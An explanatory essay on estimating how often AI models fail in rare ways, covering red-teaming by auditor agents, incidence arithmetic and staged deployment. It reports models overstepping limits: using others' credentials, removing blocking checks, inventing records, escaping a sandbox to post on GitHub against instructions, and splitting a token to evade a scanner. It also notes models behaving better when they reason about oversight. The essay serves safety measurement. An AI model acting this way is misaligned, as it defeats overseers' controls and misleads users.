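In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) search for whole categories of user queries that lead a model to break a written specification of its character. These categories are broad enough to occur in real use, so a developer could count how often they do. The developer must write the specification in advance but need not predict how the model will break it.

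OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that may be too rare to appear in routine traffic or too harmful to risk in live use. An agent can change a task or its environment, see how the model responds and adapt its next attempt. OpenAI has used these agents to find models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. It can also use the same situations to test whether its safeguards would stop the model.

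Such an agent can create conditions that have never occurred in live traffic. It doesn't need a description of the failure in advance, but it does have to recognise the failure when it happens. Its results don't show how common the failure is, because the agent chose the conditions to cause it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) states that "finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability". Counting how many agents succeed wouldn't help either. If nine out of ten find the same failure, it is easy to find with that kind of search, but it could still be very rare in live traffic.

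A developer could combine an audit with traffic records to get a rough estimate:

incidence from one situation = share of runs in which the situation arises × share of those runs that fail.

Suppose an audit finds that when a model's own password has been refused and a colleague's is available, the model uses the colleague's in 20% of runs. If that situation arises in 1 of every 2 million real runs, the failure occurs in 1 of every 10 million. If it arises in 1 of every 20,000, the failure occurs in 1 of every 100,000. To help measure how often the situation arises, a simple program could search the records of every run for refused passwords, which would take much less work than judging the model's conduct in all of them.

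The share of runs that fail may differ between an audit and real use. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about how they were being overseen respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests could therefore overestimate the failure rate for such models, though they could underestimate it for others. Jones and colleagues add that people searching for failures can find some that are too rare to ever matter and miss others because they looked in the wrong place.

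### Failures that old traffic cannot contain

Methods that rely on past traffic can fail when a new model can do things that earlier ones could not. OpenAI described an example in July 2026 involving a long-running model. In one internal evaluation, OpenAI asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, the environment meant to prevent outside access, then used the weakness to post on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step.

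In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole token never appeared in what the scanner checked. OpenAI notes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even when nobody would approve the result.

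A rare failure can become common just because a model keeps trying. If each attempt to get around a restriction has a 1% chance of success, a model that makes up to 100 independent attempts will get through 63% of the time. Records from a model that stops after one attempt would usually show the restriction and the unsuccessful attempt, but not the further attempts a more persistent model would make.

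Deployment simulation could present the new model with the same restriction, but to reproduce the Slack case it would have had to let the model continue for an hour and imitate a weakness in the sandbox that no earlier model had found. Reweighting old records would not help either, because they contain no such cases to weight. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that oversampling would not be enough if a new model's abilities create risks that old conversations don't bring out.

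The long-running model's failures appeared in limited internal use, so they were probably not very rare for that model. A small trial is much less informative about rare failures. A failure that never appeared in 10,000 monitored runs could still affect about 1 run in 3,300.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

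Expanding access gradually limits how many cases of an unseen failure are likely to occur at each stage. By the rule of three, N runs without a case put an upper limit of 3/N on the failure's rate. At that rate, another N runs would produce three cases on average, and 10N runs would produce 30. These estimates hold only if the monitor would have recognised the failure and the new users give the model similar work. If they give it longer tasks or more powerful tools, the earlier runs may provide little evidence about what it will do.
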